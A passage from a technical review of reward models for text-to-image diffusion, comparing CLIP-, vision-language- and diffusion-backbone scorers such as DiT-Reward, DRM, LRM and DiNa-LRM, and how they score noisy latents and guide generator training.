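along with the same loss with images and captions swapped. An image's vector therefore has to lie closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. If the image shows a cat and the rest of the batch shows bridges and birthday cakes, recognising a cat is enough. Noticing that the cat has five legs lowers the loss only if captions mention such things, and they rarely do. BLIP adds two tasks to this one: deciding whether a caption fits an image, and writing a caption. PickScore and HPSv2 build on CLIP, and ImageReward builds on BLIP.

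A large vision-language model feeds the output of an image encoder into a language model and learns to describe images and answer questions about them. It is trained on far more text than CLIP, which should help with long or complex prompts. However, *DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) argues that these models share CLIP's weakness because their image encoders come from CLIP-style training, which favours what an image contains over how it looks.

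A diffusion model's loss covers every entry of the latent. A smeared whisker adds less to the error than a missing cat, but it still counts, so the network has to represent texture, lighting and composition to predict well. The diffusion model also takes latents as input, so a surrogate built on it doesn't need a decoder. It is less clear how well the model learns to check an image against a prompt. At high noise the prompt helps it predict what the image contains, but in a nearly clean latent the content is already visible and the prompt adds little.

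The two main designs for diffusion networks are the U-Net and the diffusion transformer. A U-Net has an encoder half that shrinks the latent's grid in stages and a decoder half that enlarges it. LaSRO keeps only the encoder half. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small patches and treats each patch as a token. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, these image tokens pass through the same attention layers as the text tokens. The number of tokens stays the same through all of a transformer's layers, so there is no obvious halfway point, and anyone who builds a reward model on one has to choose which layers to read.

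### LaSRO's comparison with CLIP and BLIP

Jia and colleagues compared a U-Net encoder with CLIP and BLIP backbones of similar size. The U-Net encoder generalised better, ran faster and used less memory.

All three backbones took SDXL latents as input, but only the U-Net was pretrained on latents. CLIP's first layer expects three colour channels and an SDXL latent has four, so at least that layer has to change, and the later layers then receive features unlike those they were trained on. This handicaps CLIP however good its features are on ordinary images. The result is still useful to someone who needs a latent reward model and has only the standard pretrained networks to choose from. It doesn't show that diffusion features beat CLIP features when CLIP runs on ordinary images. Testing that would require giving CLIP and BLIP the decoded images.

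Another fair comparison would be a CLIP model trained directly on latents. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) describes one, called Latent-CLIP. Its image encoder takes the 64 × 64 × 4 latents of SDXL-Turbo's VAE and is pretrained to match them with captions in the usual way. The smaller of its two versions took roughly 13,500 A100 GPU-hours to train, and the larger took about 25,000. LaSRO's surrogate needed only about 96 GPU-hours of pretraining, on faster H100s, because it started from a diffusion model that was already trained. Latent-CLIP also has a small mismatch, since it was trained on VAE encodings of real images, which may differ from a generator's latents.

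### A language model and a diffusion transformer on the same data

Differences in training data can easily outweigh differences between backbones, so the most informative comparisons hold the data fixed. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons of real photographs and images from 16 generators. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, except where Midjourney users had already picked a favourite. The team combined HPDv3 with older datasets and trained three backbones under the same conditions. On HPDv3's test pairs, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL picked the preferred image 76.9% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 66.3% with 2 billion, while a large CLIP model did so 63.5% of the time.

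CLIP beat the 2-billion-parameter vision-language model on all three of the older test sets, so vision-language models are not always better judges than CLIP. CLIP's 63.5% also looks too low, because PickScore, a CLIP model from 2023 that never trained on HPDv3, scored 65.6% on the same pairs. Every backbone used the same settings, and settings that suit a 7-billion-parameter language model may suit CLIP badly.

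Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, then trained a diffusion transformer on the same mixture of data as HPSv3. The backbone is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (SD3.5-Large), with 8.1 billion parameters in 38 layers. It scores an image as follows:

1. Encode the image with the VAE and mix in a trace of noise ($t = 0.005$). The backbone learned from noisy latents, so a perfectly clean one would be unfamiliar.
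2. Run this latent and the prompt through the transformer.
3. At layers 15, 23, 28 and 37, counting from 0, average the vectors of all the image tokens.
4. Join the four averages and pass them through a small multilayer perceptron, which outputs the score.

In symbols, with $H_\ell^{(i)}$ for the vector of image token $i$ at layer $\ell$ and $N$ for the number of image tokens,

$$\bar H_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_\ell^{(i)}, \qquad R = \text{MLP}\big(\bar H_{15},\, \bar H_{23},\, \bar H_{28},\, \bar H_{37}\big).$$

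Each average has 2,432 entries, so the head receives 9,728 numbers. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss updates the transformer and the head, and the head's learning rate is four times the transformer's. The VAE and the text encoders stay fixed.

Yang and colleagues report that DiT-Reward beats HPSv3 on all four of their test sets, but most of the margins are tiny. DiT-Reward scored 85.6% on HPDv2's test pairs and 77.6% on HPDv3's, while HPSv3 scored 85.4% and 76.9%. On ImageReward's pairs the lead is 0.2 points. The 1.6-point lead on Pick-a-Pic depends on the team's own retest of HPSv3, which gave 65.1%. Ma and colleagues had reported 72.8%, which would put HPSv3 well ahead. On HPDv3, *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.0% for HPSv3, which is 0.9 points below Yang and colleagues' figure. That difference is larger than DiT-Reward's 0.7-point lead.

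The results are best read as a tie between HPSv3 and DiT-Reward, which is impressive because DiT-Reward's backbone was trained only to remove noise. HPSv3 has a slight advantage from its loss function, which allows for uncertain labels by using a predicted mean and spread for each score. When Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 with the plain Bradley-Terry loss that DiT-Reward uses, it scored 76.3% on HPDv3. DiT-Reward, however, has a larger backbone, plus about 5 billion parameters in its text encoders.

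The two reward models also change a generator in different ways. Yang and colleagues used each one to train SD3.5-Large with Flow-GRPO, the policy-gradient method, and had GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash grade the images out of 10. The overall grades below are averages over 18 checkpoints.

| Generator | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Large, before training | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Trained with HPSv3 | 7.18 | 6.61 |
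| Trained with DiT-Reward | 7.41 | 7.02 |

By GPT-5's grades, training with HPSv3 made images slightly worse on average. DiT-Reward's advantage came from visual quality, realism and detail. Its grades for matching the prompt were about 0.1 points lower than HPSv3's, a gap that opened late in training. These differences are roughly what one would expect from the two kinds of pretraining. They are also a reason for caution about using DiT-Reward's backbone in surrogates that imitate a cat counter or a text reader, since those targets depend entirely on matching the prompt.

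### A smaller transformer that also reads noise

DRM, presented at CVPR 2026, builds on the 2.5-billion-parameter SD3.5-Medium. Zhang, Yang and colleagues remove its last three layers to bring it close to the size of the smaller Qwen2-VL. A linear layer shortens each image token's vector, and the tokens are put back into a two-dimensional grid. The grid goes through a small convolutional network, followed by pooling and a final linear layer that outputs the score. The training data resemble HPSv3's, with 1.4 million pairs from HPDv3, Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward. Training adds a random amount of noise to every latent, so the model can also score images partway through sampling.

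On clean images, DRM scored 74.0% on HPDv3, compared with 66.3% for Qwen2-VL-2B. It also led on the other three test sets, by margins from 1.4 points on HPDv2 to 9.8 on Pick-a-Pic. The team takes this as strong evidence that diffusion backbones make more efficient reward models. But it took its Qwen2-VL-2B figures from Ma and colleagues' backbone comparison, where that model scored below CLIP on three of four test sets. Qwen2-VL-2B might well have come closer to DRM in a run tuned for it.

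DRM also provides the most direct evidence that pretraining matters. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also trained the same network from random weights, but they compare that run on 256-pixel images with a pretrained run on 512-pixel images, which mixes the effects of pretraining and resolution. When both runs used 256-pixel images, accuracy on HPDv3 after one epoch (one pass through the data) was 59.3% from random weights and 71.9% from pretrained weights. Two more epochs raised the first figure only to 63.0%. Moving the pretrained model from 256 to 512 pixels added 2.1 points, so a change in resolution can matter more than the whole difference between DiT-Reward and HPSv3.

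The paper's subtitle promises "step-wise guidance", a phrase that suggests following a gradient, as in classifier guidance. DRM's method is selection. At each of the sampler's 50 steps, it draws $k$ candidates for the next, slightly cleaner latent, scores them all, and keeps the best:

$$z_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{i \le k} R(z^{(i)}, c).$$

With $k=6$, the average ImageReward score rose from 1.01 to 1.15 and the HPSv3 score from 8.95 to 9.49. Sampling took 9.8 seconds per image instead of 2.9. In that time, the ordinary sampler could produce three complete images and keep the highest-scoring one. The paper doesn't include this comparison, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from judging unfinished images and how much from having more images to choose from.

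DRM's training method, Step-GRPO, doesn't follow the reward gradient either. It draws several candidates for the next latent from the same starting point, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring draws more likely. This is still a policy gradient, but each step receives its own score instead of sharing the final image's score. Step-GRPO raised the generator's HPSv3 score from 8.95 to 10.28, compared with 10.07 for ordinary GRPO with DRM. Oddly, GRPO with HPSv3 itself as the reward only reached 9.71. LaSRO's surrogate likewise raised ImageReward more than ImageReward's own gradient did, but a smoother gradient can't be the explanation here because neither method uses the reward's gradient. DRM and HPSv3 share much of their training data, so a generator that scores well on one will often score well on the other, but it is harder to say why DRM should be easier to learn from.

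### Accuracy across backbones

The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent. "Mix" means HPDv3 combined with older preference datasets.

| Recipe | Backbone | Training data | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | HPSv3 mix | 62.4 | 63.9 | 82.3 | 63.5 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-2B | HPSv3 mix | 57.9 | 63.6 | 80.8 | 66.3 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B, Bradley-Terry loss | HPSv3 mix | 66.1 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 76.3 |
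| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B, uncertainty loss | HPSv3 mix | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| DiT-Reward | SD3.5-Medium | HPSv3 mix | 57.9 | 60.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| DiT-Reward | SD3.5-Large, frozen | HPSv3 mix | 57.5 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 72.3 |
| DiT-Reward | SD3.5-Large | HPSv3 mix | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 |
| DRM | SD3.5-Medium, last 3 layers removed | DRM mix | 64.1 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 74.0 |
| DiNa-LRM | SDXL U-Net | HPDv3 | 60.9 | – | 81.0 | 74.9 |
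| DiNa-LRM | SD3.5-Medium, first 12 layers | HPDv3 | 60.3 | – | 82.1 | 75.0 |
| DiNa-LRM | FLUX.1-dev, first 19 layers | HPDv3 | 59.0 | – | 81.2 | 72.6 |
| DiNa-LRM | Z-Image-Turbo, first 16 layers | HPDv3 | 60.1 | – | 81.8 | 71.6 |

Rows with the same training recipe are comparable, though one recipe may not suit every backbone. HPSv3 and DiT-Reward share their training data, so their rows are comparable on every test set except Pick-a-Pic. DRM's training data is similar to HPSv3's but not identical. DiNa-LRM, the latent reward model from Liu and colleagues, trained only on HPDv3, using about 0.8 million pairs, so its lower accuracy on ImageReward's pairs may reflect missing data rather than a weaker backbone. The Pick-a-Pic column is unreliable for comparing recipes, because HPSv3's score there varies by 7.7 points depending on who tests it.

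SD3.5-Medium scores 71.5%, 74.0% and 75.0% on HPDv3 under three different recipes. The 3.5-point spread is five times DiT-Reward's lead over HPSv3, and the highest score comes from the version with only half the layers. The difference between recipes is even larger with SDXL's U-Net. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier latent reward model, LRM, to score noisy latents. In Liu and colleagues' tests, LRM averaged 61.7% with the SDXL backbone, and DiNa-LRM averaged 71.6% with the same one. LRM came out before HPDv3, so much of the gap probably comes from the training data.

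The table's CLIP row used pixels, so it also gives a rough answer to the question that LaSRO's test left open. CLIP scored about 1.5 points higher than DiNa-LRM's U-Net on ImageReward's pairs and 1.3 points higher on HPDv2, but 11.4 points lower on HPDv3. The two models differ in data and tuning, so the comparison proves little, but it doesn't support the idea that diffusion features are better at everything. Their advantage is concentrated on HPDv3, which has images from more recent generators. Judging those images may depend less on spotting gross mistakes and more on fine visual quality.

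Studies disagree on whether a larger diffusion model makes a better backbone. With DiT-Reward, Yang and colleagues found gains of 5.8 to 9.1 points from SD3.5-Medium to SD3.5-Large. But SD3.5-Medium did much better in the other two recipes, which suggests that DiT-Reward's version was poorly tuned and that these gains overstate the benefit of size. Liu and colleagues found no benefit, as the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev did worse than SD3.5-Medium. However, they removed the later layers of the FLUX and Z-Image models and acknowledge that they didn't search for the best layers in them. A larger backbone probably helps if the reward model uses features from the right layers.

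### Which layers to read

Yang and colleagues froze SD3.5-Large and trained a small head on one layer at a time to find where a diffusion transformer holds information about preferences. Accuracy on HPDv3 rose from 58.7% at layer 0 to 72.0% at layer 24, then fell towards the last layer. The fall makes sense because the last layers have to turn the network's representation of the image back into a prediction for each latent entry. LaSRO leaves out the U-Net's decoder half and DRM cuts the last three transformer layers, so both avoid much of this final conversion.

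Reading several layers helps only a little. Neighbouring layers hold nearly the same information, with similarities of around 0.94 within a group and 0.71 to 0.75 between groups. The best pair, one layer from each of two different groups, reached 72.7%. The frozen backbone with all four of DiT-Reward's layers reached 72.3%, only 0.3 points more than layer 24 alone. Four layers may help more when the backbone is also trained, but DiT-Reward does not test this.

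Choosing how much of the network to run is separate from choosing how many layers to read. Liu and colleagues ran only the first part of SD3.5-Medium and varied where they stopped. Their averages include GenAI-Bench, another set of human preferences.

| Layers run | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 68.1 |
| 12 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 71.5 |
| 16 | 82.6 | 75.2 | 71.9 |
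| 20 | 83.4 | 75.4 | 72.8 |

Stopping after 8 layers lowers accuracy a lot. Beyond 12, accuracy on HPDv3 barely changes while the average keeps rising, so the later layers mostly help on images and judgements unlike the training data. A surrogate needs this robustness because training pushes the generator towards images that the surrogate has not seen. The surrogate runs in every training step, so removing the later layers would save compute, but a test on held-out pairs from the training dataset would miss the loss of robustness.

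### The head

The head matters less for accuracy than the layers do. Liu and colleagues tried three heads on the same backbone. Averaging the token features gave 71.0% over the four test sets, and a small transformer followed by averaging gave 71.1%. Their default head gave 71.5%. It has four learned vectors, called queries, that attend to the image and text tokens to gather information for the score. The three results differ by at most half a point, and without repeated runs we can't tell how much of that is chance.

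The choice of features given to the head may matter more. In preliminary tests, Liu and colleagues found that including features from the text tokens was one of the few choices with a large effect. DiT-Reward's head uses only image tokens. These have already attended to the prompt inside the transformer, but if the prompt asks for four cats and the image shows three, the error may barely change an average over the whole image. Yang and colleagues suggest adding text tokens to make their model more sensitive to the prompt.

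Averaging has another consequence that a test of pairwise accuracy can't reveal. Suppose the head reads one layer and sees only the average $\bar H$ of its $N$ image tokens. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial H^{(i)}} = \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial \bar H}$$

for every token $i$. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $i$, so the head passes back the same vector for the cat's deformed paw as for the wall behind it. Any difference between the two has to come from the backbone's own derivatives. A deep backbone can supply that difference, since attention mixes information across positions. With a convolutional head like LaSRO's or DRM's, the derivative can already vary from place to place before it reaches the backbone, provided the head has nonlinear layers. This seems like a real reason to prefer such a head in a surrogate, but DRM and DiT-Reward can't confirm it,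 because both train their generators from reward values alone.

### Freeze, adapt or train in full

A frozen backbone can work surprisingly well. Yang and colleagues froze SD3.5-Large, trained a head of about 10 million parameters, and got 72.3% accuracy on HPDv3, more than Ma and colleagues got by training every weight of CLIP or Qwen2-VL-2B. But the frozen model did worse than the trained CLIP on the three older test sets. Training the whole transformer raised accuracy by 5.3 points on HPDv3 and by 9.5 points on ImageReward's pairs.

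Liu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from adapting the backbone with LoRA. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 75.0% on HPDv3, and from 70.3% to 71.5% on average over four test sets. LoRA restricts weight changes more than full training does, which could account for the smaller gain. But their frozen model also scored higher on HPDv3 than the frozen SD3.5-Large, despite its much smaller backbone. Its head attends to text tokens as well as image tokens, and it takes much noisier latents as input. The noise level has a large effect on diffusion features. Either difference could let the frozen model recover information that Yang and colleagues obtained only by training the backbone.

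The choice of backbone also depends on how the surrogate will be trained after pretraining. LaSRO's half-size network is small enough to keep updating in full while the generator learns. Fully training an 8-billion-parameter transformer is much more demanding, so LoRA is a reasonable compromise, particularly when the surrogate and the generator start from the same model and can share one copy of the frozen weights.

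### Matching the generator's latents

A diffusion backbone is useful as a latent reward model only if it works in the generator's latent space. SDXL's latents have four channels and Stable Diffusion 3.5's have sixteen, so an SDXL surrogate can't score SD3.5 latents unless they are first decoded to pixels and re-encoded. Within a model family, the reward model can be smaller than the generator. Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-Large with gradients from a reward model built on SD3.5-Medium, and the generator's PickScore, which was not used in training, rose along with the reward.

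The choice of backbone is therefore narrower in practice than the table suggests. For a step-distilled generator from the SDXL family, such as LaSRO's, the obvious candidate is SDXL's U-Net or a smaller relative. The U-Net's age doesn't seem to hurt it much. With DiNa-LRM's recipe, it matched the 12-layer version of SD3.5-Medium and scored only 1.2 points below the 20-layer version on average.

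## Can the predictor score images that are still noisy?

Diffusion pretraining teaches a model to denoise latents at every noise level, so a reward model with a diffusion backbone can also score unfinished images. Such a predictor takes the noise level as an extra input and returns a score $R(z_t, c, t)$. Its gradient $\nabla_{z_t} R(z_t, c, t)$ shows how the latent should change at any sampling step. If the reward only scores finished images, getting this information for an early latent requires backpropagating through every later step.

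The early steps matter because they settle the layout, and it is usually too late to add another object once fine details appear. At $t=0.8$, a latent entry is 0.2 parts image and 0.8 parts noise, a ratio of one to four. Averaging over a patch of 16 × 16 positions shrinks the noise sixteenfold, while a shape that fills the patch keeps its full strength, so the ratio becomes four to one. The outline of a large cat is therefore still detectable at a noise level that hides its whiskers.

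### The blurred preview

A pixel-space reward model can't take a noisy latent as input. The usual workaround is a preview. The generator predicts the noise $\hat\epsilon$, which gives an estimate of the clean latent,

$$\hat z = \frac{z_t - t\,\hat\epsilon}{1-t},$$

and the decoder turns this estimate into pixels for the reward model to score.

At high noise the preview is a blur, because it averages all the clean latents compatible with $z_t$. Suppose the prompt asks for one cat, which could still end up on the left or the right. The average has a faint cat on each side, so a counter may find two cats or none, although every finished image would contain exactly one. Scoring the average image is therefore not equivalent to averaging the scores of the possible finished images. The reward model was also trained on sharp images, so its score for a blur is unreliable.

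A 2024 method called SPO tries to make PickScore work on previews by fine-tuning it and adding the timestep as an input. Zhang, Da and colleagues quote its results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), whose timesteps run from 0 for a clean latent to 1,000 for pure noise. Training on timesteps up to 750 raised the generator's average PickScore from 20.56 to 21.43. Extending the range to 950 gave 19.77, below the original 20.56.

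### How LRM ranks noised latents

LRM, which Zhang, Da and colleagues released in February 2025, does without the preview. It takes its features from the generator's own U-Net and text encoder, and it learns from Pick-a-Pic. One training step runs as follows:

1. Encode the winning and losing images with the VAE, draw a random timestep, and add noise of that strength to both latents, with a separate draw for each.
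2. Run each noisy latent through the U-Net with the prompt. Average the features of the middle block and of each downsampling block over all positions.
3. Run the latent again with an empty prompt, and use the difference to strengthen the middle block's response to the text.
4. Project the image features to a vector $V$ and the last text token's features to a vector $T$ of the same length.
5. Score both latents, and update the U-Net and the text encoder with the Bradley-Terry loss.

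The score is a scaled cosine similarity, as in CLIP:

$$R(z_t, c, t) = \tau\,\frac{V \cdot T}{\lVert V\rVert\,\lVert T\rVert}.$$

The cosine can't exceed 1, so the scores can only drift apart without limit if $\tau$ grows too. It starts at about 14.3.

The third step addresses a weakness of diffusion features, which Zhang, Da and colleagues found to be only loosely related to the prompt. With $V_c$ for the middle-block features with the prompt and $V_\varnothing$ for those without it, the strengthened features are

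$$V_c + (g-1)(V_c - V_\varnothing), \qquad g = 7.5 .$$

Setting $g=1$ turns the correction off. A larger $g$ exaggerates the prompt's effect, much as classifier-free guidance does during image generation. In tests on SD1.5, raising $g$ from 1 to 7.5 increased the correlation between the reward model's score gaps and CLIP's from 0.32 to 0.36. The GenEval score of the generator trained with that reward model rose from 46.6 to 48.4, but its aesthetic score fell slightly. The correction needs a second pass through much of the network.

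### Does a preference survive added noise?

The people who labelled Pick-a-Pic looked at finished images, but LRM applies their labels to noisy ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues explicitly assume that if one clean latent is better than another, it remains better after both receive equally strong noise. This is doubtful. Suppose a prompt asks for four cats, and an image of three cats with superb fur is preferred to an image of four cats with dull fur. Heavy noise hides the fur but not the number of cats, so the latent labelled as better now looks worse.

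Such conflicts are common in Pick-a-Pic. Nearly half of the winning images have a lower aesthetic score than the losing ones, and about 40% match the prompt less well according to CLIP. Over 70% of winners do worse on at least one of the two measures.

LRM addresses this by filtering the data. It keeps a pair only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser on two measures of prompt matching, CLIP and VQAScore, and its aesthetic score isn't too far below the loser's. The table shows how different aesthetic limits affect an SD1.5 generator trained with the resulting reward model.

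| Aesthetic deficit allowed | Win-lose pairs | Aesthetic score | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 511,840 | 5.77 | 45.7 | 21.49 |
| 0 | 101,573 | 6.39 | 45.8 | 21.61 |
| 0.5 | 168,539 | 5.95 | 48.4 | 21.69 |
| 1 | 201,885 | 5.75 | 48.6 | 21.47 |

The strictest filter produced a reward model that mostly rewarded aesthetics, and the loosest produced one whose scores correlated slightly negatively with the aesthetic predictor's. Zhang, Da and colleagues chose the middle setting. It clearly helps, but the experiment doesn't show that it helps for the stated reason. The filter removes pairs in which automatic scores conflict with the human label, without using noisy latents, so it could improve training at any noise level, including zero.

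The assumption is also stronger than necessary. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require every label to agree with what is visible in the noisy latents. With enough data, it pushes the predicted probability towards the frequency with which similar-looking latents win. If the image with the right number of cats wins 55% of the time, the pairs it lost to an image with superb fur are part of the evidence for that 55%. Discarding them makes the visible layout seem to matter more to the annotators than it did. This bias may be welcome if the reward is meant to measure whether the number of cats is right.

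### LPO uses the scores, not their gradients

Latent Preference Optimization (LPO), LRM's companion method, uses LRM's scores to choose training pairs. It doesn't follow the reward gradient, so any scorer of noisy latents could replace LRM, even one that isn't differentiable.

At each of 20 sampling steps, LPO draws four candidates for the next latent from the same starting point. LRM scores all four. A softmax turns the highest and lowest scores into two probabilities that add up to 1, and if these differ by more than a threshold, the two latents become a preference pair. For SD1.5 the threshold runs from 0.35 to 0.5, so the winner needs a probability of at least 0.675 to 0.75. The threshold is lower at steps where the sampler adds less randomness and the candidates are more alike. With $z'$ for the shared starting point, the generator then minimises

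$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(z^w\mid z',c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^w\mid z',c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(z^l\mid z',c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^l\mid z',c)}\right),$$

which is the DPO loss for a single step. The reward doesn't appear in it, and nothing in the results tests whether $\nabla_{z_t} R$ points in a useful direction. Zhang, Da and colleagues mention reward-gradient training only as future work.

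LPO also uses LRM for comparisons that its training didn't cover. LRM learned to compare noised versions of two different images, but the four candidates share a parent and differ only in the latest random draw. The threshold probably helps here because it discards comparisons where the scores are too close.

Removing the preview makes the sampling step about six times faster than SPO's. The table gives total training time in A100 GPU-hours, including the time to train the reward model where there is one.

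| Generator | Diffusion-DPO | SPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | 240 | 80 | 23 |
| SDXL | 2,560 | 234 | 92 |

LPO is therefore 10 to 28 times faster than Diffusion-DPO and 2.5 to 3.5 times faster than SPO. The comparison with SPO is a fairer measure of the time saved by latent scoring, because LPO and SPO both generate their own pairs from 4,000 prompts, whereas Diffusion-DPO has no reward model and trains on a fixed collection of more than 950,000 pairs.

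LPO raised SDXL's GenEval score from 49.4 to 59.3 and its PickScore from 21.65 to 22.86. Five human evaluators also preferred LPO's images to those of SPO and Diffusion-DPO on 200 prompts. The SD1.5 version of LRM also improved Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has the same VAE, but it lowered GenEval to 40.9 on SDXL, which has a different VAE.

The most informative experiment varied the timesteps at which LPO trains SD1.5.

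| Method | Timesteps | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 20.56 | 0.01 | 42.6 |
| LPO | 0–700 | 21.02 | 0.31 | 44.9 |
| LPO | 750–950 | 21.54 | 0.63 | 48.3 |
| LPO | 0–950 | 21.69 | 0.66 | 48.4 |
| SPO | 0–750 | 21.22 | 0.17 | 40.5 |

The five noisiest steps alone give almost all of the improvement. (The SPO row is from Zhang, Da and colleagues' own test of the released model, which scored lower than the published 21.43.) On the cleaner steps, where previews are sharp, neither method is clearly better, since SPO has the higher PickScore but LPO does better on the other two measures. So LRM's main advantage seems to be that it works on noisy steps, where previews fail. But it depends on being given the correct noise level. When the team always gave LRM a timestep of 0, the trained generator's PickScore fell to 19.64, below the untrained model's.

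### Letting the predictor be less certain

LRM treats every label as equally trustworthy at every noise level. DiNa-LRM, which Liu and colleagues released in February 2026, builds the growing uncertainty into the loss. It uses Thurstone's model and makes the width of the Gaussian depend on $t$:

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{R(z_t^w,c,t) - R(z_t^l,c,t)}{\sqrt{2v(t)}}\right), \qquad v(t) = 0.1^2 + 2t^2 .$$

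The constant 0.1 represents disagreement among people who see clean images, and the $2t^2$ term represents uncertainty from the noise. Liu and colleagues set both by hand. With a score gap of 0.5, the higher-scoring image is nearly certain to win the comparison on clean latents, but its chance falls to 73% at $t=0.4$ and 62% at $t=0.8$.

To limit the damage that mislabelled pairs do under Thurstone's model, DiNa-LRM replaces the logarithm with the fidelity loss,

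$$L = 1 - \sqrt{p},$$

which can never exceed 1. Let $x$ be the score gap divided by $\sqrt{2v(t)}$. The pull on $x$ is $\varphi(x)/\big(2\sqrt{\Phi(x)}\big)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. It peaks at about 0.32 for pairs that the network has slightly the wrong way round. At $x=-3$ it is down to 0.06, and at $x=-4$ to 0.01. In effect, the loss gives up on pairs that the network confidently contradicts. That is sensible if most of them are labelling errors and harmful if they are the hard cases.

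DiNa-LRM samples the noise level $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 during training. Unlike LRM, it adds the same noise to both latents in a pair, so their difference is exactly $(1-t)(z^w - z^l)$. This difference is noise-free, which should make the comparison easier to learn. The reward head also uses $t$ to rescale and shift the backbone's features.

To check how much the scores depend on the noise draw, Liu and colleagues scored 1,000 pairs from HPDv3 ten times each, with fresh noise every time. In the table, the divisor is $\sqrt{2v(t)}$, calculated from the formula above, and the last column gives the average share of the ten decisions that went against the majority.

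| Noise level | Divisor | Average lead of the winner | Lead ÷ divisor | Minority decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.87 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 2.3% |
| 0.6 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 2.9% |
| 0.8 | 1.61 | 1.41 | 0.87 | 6.3% |

The predictor's decisions rarely flip, even at $t=0.8$. The scores are therefore repeatable but not necessarily right, since a predictor that always scored the brighter image higher would be just as consistent.

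The winner's lead is more surprising because it grows fivefold with noise, even though noise hides the differences between images and should bring their scores closer together. The network receives the noise level as an input, so it can enlarge its scores to offset part of the larger divisor, and it evidently does. Its confidence still falls, as the fourth column shows, but the raw scores at different noise levels are not on the same scale. Following the gradient at several noise levels would probably require rescaling it at each one to avoid giving the noisy steps extra weight.

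### What training on noise buys

DiNa-LRM's ablations show that noise improves the predictor even when it only scores finished images. All the models below share a backbone, and the figures are pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Noise in training | Variance | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($t=0$) | Fixed | 58.6 | 59.2 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
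| $t=0.2$ | Fixed | 59.6 | 62.9 | 74.7 | 68.0 | 66.3 |
| $t=0.7$ | Fixed | 59.9 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 68.0 | 68.8 |
| Uniform | Fixed | 60.9 | 78.7 | 75.1 | 68.0 | 70.7 |
| Uniform | Grows with noise | 60.3 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 71.5 |

The predictor trained only on clean latents reached 59.2% accuracy on HPDv2, not far above guessing, while the one trained with uniformly sampled noise reached 78.7%. On HPDv3, the dataset both were trained on, they differed by less than one point. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that noise mainly helps with unfamiliar data. The results fit that conclusion, but the gain was large only on HPDv2. It was 2.3 points on ImageReward's pairs and 0.5 on GenAI-Bench.

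A possible explanation is that clean latents contain fine traces of the generator that made them. A network can learn that images with certain traces tend to win in HPDv3, which is useless or misleading on HPDv2's older generators. Noise would hide these traces, so the network would have to rely on content. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but the rows for single noise levels are consistent with it. Accuracy on HPDv2 climbs from 59.2% to 73.8% as the training noise rises to 0.7.

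The growing variance raised HPDv2 accuracy from 78.7% to 82.1%. It made almost no difference on the other test sets, so the gain in the average comes entirely from HPDv2. It is a little odd that it helps at all, because the network can rescale its scores at each noise level and express the same probabilities with a fixed width. The benefit presumably arises during training. For the same $x$, the loss gradient with respect to the scores is about eleven times as large for a clean pair as for a pair at $t=0.8$, so the noisiest examples are less likely to disrupt what the network learns from the others.

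To score a finished image, DiNa-LRM first adds noise to it. Average accuracy was highest for noise levels between 0.3 and 0.7 and lower at both 0 and 0.8, so Liu and colleagues use 0.4 by default. The SDXL version of LRM also did better with some noise, scoring 67.4% on Pick-a-Pic at timestep 0 and 69.3% at timestep 200. But Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that DRM did best on clean latents. Its accuracy on HPDv3 fell from 74.0% at timestep 0 to 73.0% at 500 and 65.1% at 750. DRM and DiNa-LRM share a backbone, so the benefit of intermediate noise can't be a fixed property of diffusion features. Training changed all of DRM's weights but made only low-rank corrections to DiNa-LRM's, which may have left DiNa-LRM more dependent on the noise levels where the original features were most useful.

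DiNa-LRM can also combine several noise levels. It runs the backbone at $t=0.2$, 0.5 and 0.7, joins the three sets of features and applies the head once. This raised the average from 71.5% to 72.5%, and HPDv2 accuracy from 82.1% to 84.3%. With a fixed variance, the same procedure slightly lowered the average, which suggests that the calibrated version learns more distinct features at each level. However, combining three levels triples the backbone computation of a single 12-layer pass. Running 20 layers once gave a higher average, 72.8%, with only about 1.7 times the computation of that pass.

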